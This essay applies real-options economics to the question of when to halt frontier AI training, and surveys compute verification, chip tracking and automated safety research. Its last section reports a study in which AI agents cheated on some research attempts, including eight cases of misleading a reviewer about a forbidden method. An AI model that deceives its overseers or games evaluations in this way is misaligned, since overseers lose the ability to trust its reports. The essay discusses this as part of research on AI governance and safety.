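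These results depend heavily on η. If every sector could switch back, the right side of the inequality would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old. If only one sector in ten, rather than half, could not switch back, full adoption in the 2.6 percent case would take about 22 years. The 50 percent value is an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

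Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that restraint is fully reversible. A sector that holds back loses some output, but it can switch later on the same terms as everyone else. Rinehart assumes the reverse, that restraint is hard to undo while delay does little lasting harm. Each assumption suits some cases. A school system that has reorganized its teaching around AI resembles one of their sectors that cannot switch back, whereas a permanent licensing law for low-risk software is closer to Rinehart's concern.

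Acemoglu and Lensman consider a policy that includes both a restriction and its removal. In their model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve on this by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date, when the risk should be low enough to allow it. The benefit depends on the regulator lifting the ban, since otherwise those sectors would permanently lose the technology's gains.

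### A halt that can be lifted

The running example can include this possibility. Suppose that the halt has a first stage, which lasts a month and costs 3, and that completing it costs another 7. Perfect evidence arrives at the end of the first stage, just as it would if the holder had waited. If the danger is real, the holder completes the halt. Otherwise the holder lifts it. The expected loss from acting now is:

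3 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.1

Waiting has an expected loss of only 3 if the fallback is certain to remain usable. Let s be the survival chance, the probability that the holder can still use the fallback next month. If the danger is real, a holder who has waited loses 10 if the fallback has survived and 100 if it hasn't. The expected loss from waiting is therefore:

0.3 × [10s + 100(1 − s)] = 30 − 27s

The two losses are equal when s is about 92 percent. Below that, the holder should halt now. This assumes that a halt already in place can't expire, so the holder can always complete it.

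The break-even point depends on how reversible the harm and the halt are. The table also covers a halt that must run its full course, with a loss of 10, and a harm that society could half repair, reducing the loss from 100 to 50.

| | Harm is permanent (loss of 100) | Society can repair half the harm (loss of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Holder can lift the halt after the first stage | Halt now if s is below 92% | Halt now if s is below 83% |
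| Halt must run its full course | Halt now if s is below 74% | Halt now if s is below 42% |

A holder who estimates the survival chance at 80 percent should halt now in both cases in the top row and wait in both cases in the bottom row. At that survival chance, whether the halt can be lifted matters more than whether half of the harm can be repaired.

Less accurate evidence makes the ability to lift a halt less useful. After the first stage, completing the halt adds a loss of 7, so the holder should lift it only if the probability of danger is below 7 percent. The 80 percent test in the previous section gives a false alarm in 10 percent of safe cases, so the probability of danger after a quiet result is 0.06 / 0.69, or 8.7 percent. The holder would complete the halt whatever the test showed, for a total loss of 10. With the 90 percent test, the probability of danger after a quiet result is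 4.5 percent, so the holder would lift the halt. The expected loss is then 8.4, and the break-even survival chance is again about 92 percent.

If no evidence arrives during the halt, the advantage disappears. By the end of the first stage, the holder has lost 3 and the probability of danger is still 30 percent. Completing the halt brings the total loss to 10, so the break-even survival chance falls back to 74 percent. Lifting the halt to resume training and wait for evidence leaves the holder 3 worse off than never halting.

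Restraint can sometimes produce evidence. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) argue in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* that even people who doubt that humans cause global warming should want to cut emissions, because the climate's response would help to show who is right. Raising emissions would also provide evidence, but it is harder to reverse. The comparison applies only partly to AI. A halt could show, for example, whether governments can detect forbidden training runs, but not how a more capable model behaves.

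### Halts that are hard to lift or hard to repeat

OpenAI's September pause was easy to lift because the company had imposed it alone and needed no one else's consent to end it. Lifting a halt imposed by law would require another government decision, and lifting an international one might require the consent of every country involved. Pindyck thinks environmental rules are unlikely to be revised often because agreement on a major new policy is so hard to reach, and the same difficulty could affect a halt on AI. Agreement would be even harder to reach if nobody had settled beforehand what evidence would justify resuming.

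If there is a 50 percent chance that political obstacles keep the halt in place after good news, the expected loss from halting rises from 5.1 to about 7.6, and the break-even survival chance falls from 92 to 83 percent. Starting a halt therefore requires a stronger case when the halt would be hard to lift.

One remedy is a halt that ends on a set date unless the government renews it. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* offers some support from climate policy. Its model suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it preserves flexibility. However, a halt with an end date can also lapse while it is still needed. In the running example, an even chance that the halt lapses despite real danger would raise the expected loss from 5.1 to about 19. A given chance of lifting the halt when the danger is real raises the expected loss nearly six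 times as much as the same chance of keeping it when there is no danger. An end date therefore makes sense only if renewal is very likely when the evidence points to danger.

A halt that is easy to lift can still be hard to repeat. A government that stops training, finds no danger and resumes may struggle to win support for a second halt, especially if companies have lost money and the first halt looks like a false alarm. This matters most when tests are imperfect. The 90 percent test misses a real danger in 3 percent of all cases, and a holder who cannot halt again then loses 100. If the holder learned of the mistake in time and could halt again at a loss of 10, the expected loss from starting with the liftable halt would fall from 8.4 to 5.7.

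An international shutdown of most GPUs could be hard to lift and hard to repeat, since governments would have to agree to end it and later agree to impose it again. A limit on the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable would be easier to adjust, because a government could tighten or relax it in steps. Pindyck also models a policy that regulators can tighten in steps but never relax. In his simulation without uncertainty, they cut emissions immediately from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000, then gradually to zero. With more uncertainty, the first cut is smaller, and regulators make further cuts only if the estimated harm rises.

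## Fallbacks that expire and fallbacks that improve

Inspectors who check data centers for forbidden training runs may have better tools next year, so a halt ordered then could prevent more harm than one ordered today. But by then a halt may be impossible, or a catastrophe may already have happened. If we leave aside new evidence about the danger, we can use a single inequality to determine whether the improvement is worth waiting for.

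### How fast a fallback must improve

Let e(t) be the fallback's effectiveness, meaning the share of the remaining harm it prevents if the holder uses it t months from now. Let δ be the expiry hazard and h the catastrophe hazard, both per month. If these hazards are constant, the chance that neither event has happened by month t is exp(−(δ + h)t). A plan to use the fallback in month t therefore prevents, on average, this share of the harm:

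e(t) × exp(−(δ + h)t)

Waiting a little longer raises effectiveness at a rate of e′ per month. It also brings a chance of δ + h per month that the holder loses the whole of e. Waiting is worthwhile as long as e′ is larger than (δ + h)e, or equivalently:

e′/e > δ + h

The holder should wait as long as the fallback's monthly percentage growth in effectiveness exceeds the combined hazard. If effectiveness isn't growing, any hazard above zero is a reason to act now, provided the fallback is worth using.

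Suppose that a fallback would prevent 40 percent of the harm today, and that better tools gradually bring this toward 80 percent:

e(t) = 0.8 − 0.4 × exp(−t/12)

Effectiveness initially grows by 3.3 percentage points a month, or 8.3 percent of its starting level. If the combined hazard is 10 percent a month, which exceeds this growth rate, the holder should act at once. If the hazard is 4 percent a month, the holder should wait about 5.2 months, until effectiveness has reached 54 percent and its growth has slowed to 4 percent a month.

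| Months waited | Effectiveness when used | Average share of harm prevented at a 2% monthly hazard | At 4% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5.2 | 54% | 49% | 44% | 32% |
| 12 | 65% | 51% | 40% | 20% |
| 24 | 75% | 46% | 29% | 7% |

At a 4 percent hazard, acting on the best date prevents only 4 percentage points more harm than acting today, while waiting two years prevents 11 points less. Mistakes about the hazard matter more than small mistakes about the date. A holder who believes the hazard is 2 percent would wait about 11 months. If the hazard is really 10 percent, that wait prevents about 21 percent of the harm, while acting at once would prevent 40 percent. If the holder acts at once when the hazard is only 2 percent, the fallback prevents 40 percent of the harm instead of 51.

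The percentage growth matters, rather than the number of points gained, because a holder with a better fallback has more to lose. If the fallback prevented 70 percent of the harm, the same gain of 3.3 points a month would improve it by only 4.8 percent.

The inequality can mislead when improvement comes in jumps. Suppose effectiveness will stay at 40 percent for six months and then rise to 60 percent when a new monitoring tool is ready. Today's growth rate is zero, but waiting for the tool is still better if the combined hazard is below about 6.8 percent a month. The holder therefore has to compare acting now with waiting the full six months.

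The inequality also leaves out the cost of using the fallback, which can be a strong reason to wait. Suppose that a fully effective fallback would prevent an expected harm of 30 and costs 10 to use, as in the running example, and that neither number changes during the wait. At 40 percent effectiveness, the net benefit is only 12 − 10 = 2, so a small improvement raises it by a large percentage. The best date to use the fallback is about 11.7 months away at a 4 percent hazard and 5.4 months away at 10 percent. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 30, the cost hardly matters, and the best date is 5.3 months away at a 4 percent hazard and right away at 10 percent.

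### Fallbacks that can improve after activation

So far, we have assumed that a fallback triggered today stays only as effective as it is today. A company buying software faces a similar problem if it can't easily upgrade later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait for better AI. An installed system benefits from only a share of later progress. When that share is small, faster progress can give the company a reason to delay installation, because a system installed now would soon fall behind.

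In one of Tewari's illustrations, expected AI capability rises from 1 to 1.8. If an installed system captures 20 percent of the improvement, installing it now is worth −0.098, compared with 0.014 for waiting and 0.117 for a pilot. If it captures 80 percent, installing it now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. The model concerns business adoption and its numbers aren't estimates from real companies, but fallbacks also differ in how much they can gain from later improvements. The prospect of better inspection tools is a much weaker reason to postpone a halt if inspectors can start using them after it begins than if a treaty fixes the inspection methods for years.

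### How likely the fallback must be to survive

As before, waiting in the running example with perfect evidence next month has an expected loss of 30 − 27s, where s is the fallback's survival chance. It is better than a full halt today, which loses 10, only if s is above 20/27, or about 74 percent. The two numbers in this fraction have a simple meaning. Compared with never halting, a halt today saves 30 − 10 = 20. A fallback that is certain to survive would save 27, because the holder would pay for the halt only if the danger were real. In general:

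break-even s = net benefit of halting now / expected net benefit of waiting if the fallback survives

Suppose that the loss from a halt next month is only 5. Waiting then saves 0.3 × (100 − 5) = 28.5 if the fallback survives, so the break-even survival chance falls only to 20/28.5, or about 70 percent.

Now suppose the cost stays at 10, but the halt prevents 60 percent of the harm today and 90 percent next month. Halting today saves 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8. Waiting saves 0.3 × (90 − 10) = 24 if the fallback survives. The break-even survival chance is 8/24, or about 33 percent.

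| Halt today | Halt next month | Net benefit today | Expected net benefit next month if the fallback survives | Wait if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% effective, costs 10 | 100% effective, costs 10 | 20 | 27 | 74% |
| 100% effective, costs 10 | 100% effective, costs 5 | 20 | 28.5 | 70% |
| 60% effective, costs 10 | 60% effective, costs 10 | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| 60% effective, costs 10 | 60% effective, costs 5 | 8 | 16.5 | 48% |
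| 60% effective, costs 10 | 90% effective, costs 10 | 8 | 24 | 33% |

The improvement in effectiveness matters much more than the lower cost for two reasons. First, if the danger is real, the improvement saves 30, while halving the cost saves 5. Second, the holder has less to lose by waiting when the halt is only 60 percent effective today. That alone lowers the break-even point from 74 to 53 percent, and the improvement to 90 percent effectiveness lowers it the rest of the way.

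The benefit of waiting shrinks again if the halt can still be improved after it starts. A halt that starts today at 60 percent effectiveness and reaches 90 percent before any harm occurs would save 17. The break-even survival chance is then 17/24, or about 71 percent, which is close to its original value.

A fallback may also weaken without disappearing. In the original example, the holder could justify waiting for perfect evidence even if the fallback's effectiveness were guaranteed to fall from 100 percent to about 77 percent. If it would fall further, halting today would be better.

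If the test can miss dangers, waiting is justified only at a much lower risk of expiry. With the earlier test that catches 90 percent of dangers, waiting saves 23.6 if the fallback survives, and the holder should wait only if s is above about 85 percent. For the test that catches 80 percent, the break-even point is about 96 percent, so a 5 percent chance of expiry is enough reason to halt now.

These percentages apply to the whole wait. If perfect evidence takes six months instead of one, a 74 percent chance of survival over that period allows a risk of loss of only about 4.9 percent a month. If it takes a year, the limit is about 2.5 percent a month. The holder therefore needs to know how long an investigation will take as well as how accurate it will be.

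With perfect evidence, s must also be the fallback's chance of surviving in worlds where the danger is real, because the holder doesn't need it in the others. Suppose a halt remains possible in 95 percent of the safe worlds but only 60 percent of the dangerous ones, perhaps because more dangerous models spread faster or make governments more dependent on them. The holder should halt now, because the expected loss from waiting is 30 − 27 × 0.6 = 13.8. Using the overall survival chance of 84.5 percent instead would wrongly favor waiting.

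A catastrophe during the wait has the same effect as expiry in this calculation, since the holder loses 100 either way. If both are possible, s should be the probability that neither happens before the holder can act.

### The McDonald–Siegel threshold

The running example has a single future decision date. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a firm can invest at any moment for a fixed cost, I, while the value of the project, V, moves up and down unpredictably. The firm chooses a trigger V* and invests when V first reaches it.

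A low trigger brings a small gain soon. A high one brings a larger gain, but the firm may reach it late or not at all. McDonald and Siegel show that the value of a plan with trigger V* is:

(V* − I) × (V/V*)^β

The first part is the gain when the firm invests. The second is the present value of one dollar paid when V first reaches V*, so it accounts for the length of the wait. Choosing V* to make the product as large as possible gives:

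V* = βI / (β − 1)

A larger β means that waiting reduces the value of a future gain more heavily, so it leads to a lower trigger. To find β, let r be the interest rate, q the payout rate (the income the firm gives up by not owning the project, as a share of V per year) and σ the volatility of V. Then β is the positive solution, above 1, of:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − q)β − r = 0

With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and volatility of 20 percent, the middle term disappears:

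0.02β(β − 1) − 0.04 = 0, or β² − β − 2 = 0

The solution is β = 2, so V* is 2I, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project is worth exactly its cost today, investing now would gain nothing, but the option to invest later is worth 25 percent of the cost.

McDonald and Siegel also let V drop to zero at a random moment, with a constant hazard rate λ. The drop ends the option, so λ can represent the expiry of a fallback, a catastrophe that leaves nothing to protect, or both together. The only change to the equation is that r + λ replaces r in the last term:

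½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − q)β − (r + λ) = 0

With λ at 10 percent a year and the other numbers unchanged:

0.02β(β − 1) − 0.14 = 0, or β² − β − 7 = 0

Now β is about 3.19 and V* falls to about 1.46I. For a firm whose project is worth exactly its cost, the value of the option falls from 25 percent of that cost to about 14 percent. At a hazard rate of 50 percent a year, V* is about 1.21I, so the firm still requires a margin over cost even when the option is likely to disappear soon.

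For an AI halt, V is the expected harm the halt would prevent and I is the loss it would cause. In the running example, the two are equal when the probability of danger is 10 percent. A trigger of 2I would therefore be a 20 percent probability, and 1.46I would be about 15 percent. A holder who estimates the danger at 30 percent would halt under either trigger.

The inequality for an improving fallback is closely related to this model. If V grows steadily, without volatility, the firm should wait while its net benefit, V − I, grows faster than r + λ. If the cost is also negligible and there is no discounting, the firm should wait while effectiveness grows faster than the combined hazard. In the model with volatility, 2 percent annual growth in V would raise the trigger from 2I to about 3.4I without an expiry hazard, and from 1.46I to about 1.6I with one.

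McDonald and Siegel note that the risk of sudden ruin has the opposite effect on ordinary stock options. The economist Robert Merton had shown that it makes an option on a share more valuable. Investors in a share that might become worthless expect its price to grow faster while the company survives, and the option's owner benefits from that growth. The risk that a safety fallback might expire does not automatically make it improve faster, so its holder gets no such compensation.

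### Where the investment model does not fit AI

The largest problem is that McDonald and Siegel assume that expiry, modeled as a sudden loss, is independent of ordinary movements in the project's value, V. But an AI fallback may be most likely to fail as the danger grows. If stronger models are both more dangerous and harder to contain, the holder could lose the ability to halt before reaching the trigger, so the formula would set the trigger too high.

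V also normally moves continuously in the model, so the firm can invest as soon as V reaches V*. But evidence about AI may arrive in large steps, through a new AI system's test results or a serious incident. The estimated danger could then jump from well below the trigger to far above it, leaving little time to act. The model's percentage changes also describe a probability poorly, because a probability can't rise above 100 percent and tends to move less once people are nearly certain.

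McDonald and Siegel assume that the firm knows the project's value today but not its future value. A holder of an AI fallback has only a disputed estimate of how much harm a halt would prevent, and no market from which to measure how much that estimate is likely to change. The 20 percent volatility in the example is about what McDonald and Siegel give for the stock market. At 40 percent, the trigger would be about 3.7I without expiry and 2.1I with a 10 percent yearly hazard of expiry.

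Uncertainty raises the option's value in the model because the firm benefits from good surprises and can ignore bad ones. But McDonald and Siegel cite work by Brock, Rothschild and Stiglitz showing that more variance can lower the option's value if V is close to a level at which the option ends. That case is relevant to AI if one of the surprises could be the catastrophe itself, so great uncertainty about AI may not be a reason to wait for much stronger evidence.

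Interest rates are also hard to apply to safety decisions. A firm discounts next year's income because it could invest money received this year, but it is less clear that people should discount a catastrophe because it would happen next year. If the interest and payout rates were both zero and there were no hazard, the formula would give no finite trigger, and the holder would wait forever. With the same rates and a 10 percent yearly hazard, the trigger would be about 1.56I. In a safety decision, then, the chance of losing the fallback may be the main reason to limit waiting.

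### Deadlines, constant hazards and rising hazards

The right time to act also depends on how the chance of expiry changes over time. A known deadline is the easiest to plan for, and options on shares usually have one. Merton (1973), in *Theory of Rational Option Pricing*, derived limits on option prices from little more than the assumption that investors prefer more to less. One result is that investors should not exercise a call option early if the share pays no dividends.

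Suppose an option lets its owner buy a share for $100 at any time in the next year, the share trades at $120, and the interest rate is 4 percent. Exercising now gains $20. An owner who waits a year to pay the $100 needs to set aside only about $96 today, so the option is worth at least $24. Waiting also protects the owner if the share falls below $100. An owner who wants money now would therefore get more by selling the option than by exercising it.

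Dividends can make early exercise worthwhile because only the owner of the share receives them. The textbook chapter *American Options* describes how the trigger price, at which exercise becomes worthwhile, falls as the deadline approaches. With interest and dividend rates of 4 percent and volatility of 20 percent, the trigger is near twice the exercise price when the deadline is very distant, as in the McDonald–Siegel model, and falls to the exercise price. If the dividend rate is only 2 percent, the trigger starts near 3.4 times the exercise price and is still about twice that price just before the deadline. It drops to the exercise price only at the deadline, when there is nothing left to gain by waiting.

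For a safety fallback, the closest equivalent of a dividend is the protection the holder gives up by waiting. Suppose a government's power to halt training will lapse in a year, no catastrophe can occur before then, and a later halt would cost no more and work at least as well. The government should wait until the last safe date and decide using all the evidence available by then. That date is earlier than the legal deadline if a halt takes months to organize. If a catastrophe could occur before the power lapses, the legal deadline alone would not justify waiting that long.

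If the hazard of expiry is constant, the fallback has no fixed expiry date, and one that has lasted a year is as likely to expire next month as a new one. The holder therefore has no reason to change the trigger just because time has passed, which is why McDonald and Siegel's V* stays the same from year to year.

A rising hazard is more plausible when a fallback depends on conditions that are disappearing. For example, a halt may be easy to enforce while few organizations can train dangerous models, and harder as more become able to. The trigger should then fall over time. It should also start lower than today's hazard alone would suggest, because the option will be worth less in the future. If λ is 10 percent a year now but will rise to 50 percent, the trigger today should be between 1.46I and 1.21I.

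The fallback that improves from 40 toward 80 percent effectiveness shows how much the pattern matters. In each row of the table below, the fallback lasts 25 months on average, there is no catastrophe hazard and the cost is negligible. The rising hazard starts at zero and increases by about 0.25 percentage points a month.

| Pattern of expiry | Chance that the fallback expires within a year | Best time to act | Average share of harm prevented | Share prevented by waiting until just before month 25 |
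|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known deadline at month 25 | 0% | Just before month 25 | 75% | 75% |
| Rising hazard | 17% | After 9.6 months | 55% | 34% |
| Constant hazard of 4% a month | 38% | After 5.2 months | 44% | 28% |

Acting today would prevent 40 percent of the harm in every case. A holder who mistakes either kind of hazard for a firm deadline and waits until just before month 25 would do worse than that. A holder who makes the reverse mistake, acting after 5.2 months for fear of a constant hazard when the deadline is actually firm, would prevent 54 percent of the harm instead of 75 percent.

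Adding a constant catastrophe hazard of 4 percent a month to the first row would move the best time to trigger the fallback from month 25 to month 5.2. The fallback would be as secure as before, but the catastrophe might happen before it was triggered.

A holder facing a rising hazard can avoid some mistakes by comparing the growth rate of effectiveness, e′/e, with the latest hazard estimate every month instead of fixing a date at the start. The hazard in the table starts at zero, which could make an indefinite wait look safe. By month 10 it is about 2.5 percent, while effectiveness is growing by only 2.3 percent a month, so the comparison favors acting.

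Estimating the hazard is hard because a fallback that still works provides only limited evidence about how long it will last. Suppose the hazard is constant but equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent a month, for an average of 5.5 percent. If the fallback is still usable after a year, the lower rate is now more likely, and the average estimate falls to about 3.3 percent. That would be a good reason to wait longer if effectiveness were still growing fast enough. But if the hazard may be rising, the fallback's surviving one year is much weaker evidence that it will survive the next.

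## Which AI fallbacks are improving and which are closing

Whether a fallback is worth saving for later depends on how fast it improves and how likely it is to become unavailable. AI fallbacks differ widely on both, and the same advance can strengthen one fallback while weakening another.

Much of the research on halts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its Technical Governance Team studies how governments could stop AI development and believes they should. That position may influence the team's judgments about urgency.

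### Halts enforced through chips

MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), distinguishes an Off Switch from a Halt. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed to stop AI development on demand, while a Halt is a global moratorium on frontier AI. In real-options terms, building the Off Switch creates the option and a Halt exercises it. People who doubt that a Halt will ever be necessary could still want the Off Switch, which MIRI thinks would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

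In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

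The plan works only if governments can find the chips, and they could probably find most of them now. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the key equipment and memory. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so Barnett expects tracking new chips to remain easier than finding those already sold.

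But chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. Even if most remain in large data centers, the number elsewhere could become large enough for a secret training run. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run across many small sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of six papers by its researchers describes a simulation in which someone with less than $4 billion of hardware, in clusters too small to trigger monitoring, could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be an unattractive way to train a model, but a determined government could afford it.

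Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they say the technical situation could deteriorate if governments delay.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, and nobody can make people forget a more efficient method. Barnett rates this progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of chips as difficult to reverse.

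Estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 a year. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that study's central estimate, which is that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 2026 paper also reports, from limited data, that the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

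Two estimates from December 2025 used newer models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It describes its efficiency estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the minimum compute used to reach each capability level fell. The weighted average was a factor of about 60 a year, and the median was 16. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

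The gap is partly because MIRI's estimate includes gains from post-training, the later stages of training that include teaching a model to reason. It also measures catch-up progress, which is how much cheaper it becomes to match a capability someone has already reached. That is the relevant measure if one developer has trained a dangerous model and governments want to stop others from reproducing it. But a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks the method overstates catch-up progress, and that the results are more plausible as a measure of the falling cost of reaching given benchmark scores.

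*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, casts doubt on every estimate. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers often fit a trend to only a few models, and some of these trends imply absurd gains of 30,000 times a year. The author also acknowledges that an assumption in one of his own papers could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

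The differences matter a lot for a chip-based halt. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, 100 times the proposed limit, and efficiency keeps improving at a constant rate. The second column of the table shows how long it would take before such a model could be trained within the limit. The third shows how soon governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters to a single chip to keep the same level of protection.

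| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Dangerous model fits under the 10²⁴ limit after | Cluster limit falls from 16 chips to one after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 14 months |
| 20 times | 18 months | 11 months |
| 60 times | 13 months | 8 months |

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on more efficient algorithms, as well as training. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would probably need some restriction of this kind. Sudden breakthroughs are another problem because they give little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about 7, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress at the slower rate.

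The table may also be too pessimistic, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from building bigger models rather than from new ideas. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a breakdown of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, in which changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700 and everything else accounts for a factor of 2.6.

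If that is right, a halt that stops developers from scaling up would also slow the efficiency gains that threaten it. At the pace of the remaining gains, a 16-chip limit would take about 30 years to shrink to one chip. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the breakdown extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. It also largely leaves out better data and post-training, which may explain much of the recent progress.

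### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run those models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap of 8 points on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag may have grown slightly, but the difference is too small to establish a trend.

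The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers cannot train for. The same correction would raise Epoch's figure to nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Whether the lag is four months or eight, governments have little time. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous and open developers kept their present pace, people could soon download a similarly capable model. Halting training would then not be enough, because governments would also have to control who runs the model. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Halting before anyone trains a dangerous model is therefore much easier than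 halting afterward.

### Verifying how countries use their chips

Rival governments are unlikely to maintain a halt unless each can check that the others are complying. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper on verification describes three goals: locating chips, confirming that they are not being used for large-scale training, and certifying tests of the models that countries develop.

Governments already have crude ways to verify a halt. They can look for large data centers using satellite images, power-grid data and supply-chain records, and they could send inspectors to the sites they know about. As a last resort, Barnett writes, countries could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. This would also stop the use of existing models, which would make the halt far more expensive.

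Much of the current research aims at a less disruptive halt, in which chips keep running approved models but cannot secretly train new ones. MIRI's researchers have built a classifier that recognizes training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on it. They have also shown that an inspector who knows the details of a developer's setup can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware. An exact match leaves less room to hide unauthorized work than an approximate one.

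*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a device that would keep a coded record of all data entering or leaving a data center. It estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that combines network taps with repeated calculations and could be added quickly to existing data centers. But this is a working paper, meant partly to find out where experts disagree about the design.

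These tools are not yet ready to support a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by function and feasibility, and observes that engineers have barely examined most of what policy proposals rely on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" but concedes that some of its parts, especially changes to the chips themselves, are not ready. Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. Barnett's standard is that the tools must withstand attacks by governments, not just work in a demonstration.

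A ban on algorithm research would be harder to verify than a limit on training, because a few experts with a laptop can make progress. MIRI has examined more than 20 ways to check compliance, including international search warrants and automated code reviews, and considers whistleblower protection the easiest to introduce. Verification is also easier because few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Interviewing them would reveal much less if AI systems did the research instead.

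Verification is improving from a low base, but it cannot fully make up for the spread of chips because inspectors cannot attach monitors to chips they have not found. Better tools could make a halt cheaper and harder to evade, but they would not make governments want one, so it could still fail.

### Safety research done by AI

A developer could also stop making its models stronger and use them for safety work. This fallback should improve as models improve, and there is now some direct evidence that models can do useful safety work.

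Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten ways models misbehave, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get around safeguards. For each problem, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open-weight model to behave better. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their scores and tried again for up to 48 hours.

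Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's behavior and perfect behavior it closed. They combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero if even one did not improve. They rejected methods that significantly reduced general capability. They also hid one benchmark from the agents to check that a method had changed the model's behavior and not just its test results.

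The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

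The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, which is a more modest claim than saying that agents are better researchers.

Another experiment is closer to what a fallback would require, because the agent was weaker than the model it was fixing. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65 percent on a behavioral audit, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. The agent was optimizing for that same audit, so the comparison may overstate its success.

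For each of these problems, a test could show whether the fix worked. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research without such tests, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. Some dangerous failures may be unknown or too rare to measure. Others may appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow. They write that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

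The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent submitted repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods reported in the study came from a confirmed case of cheating. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

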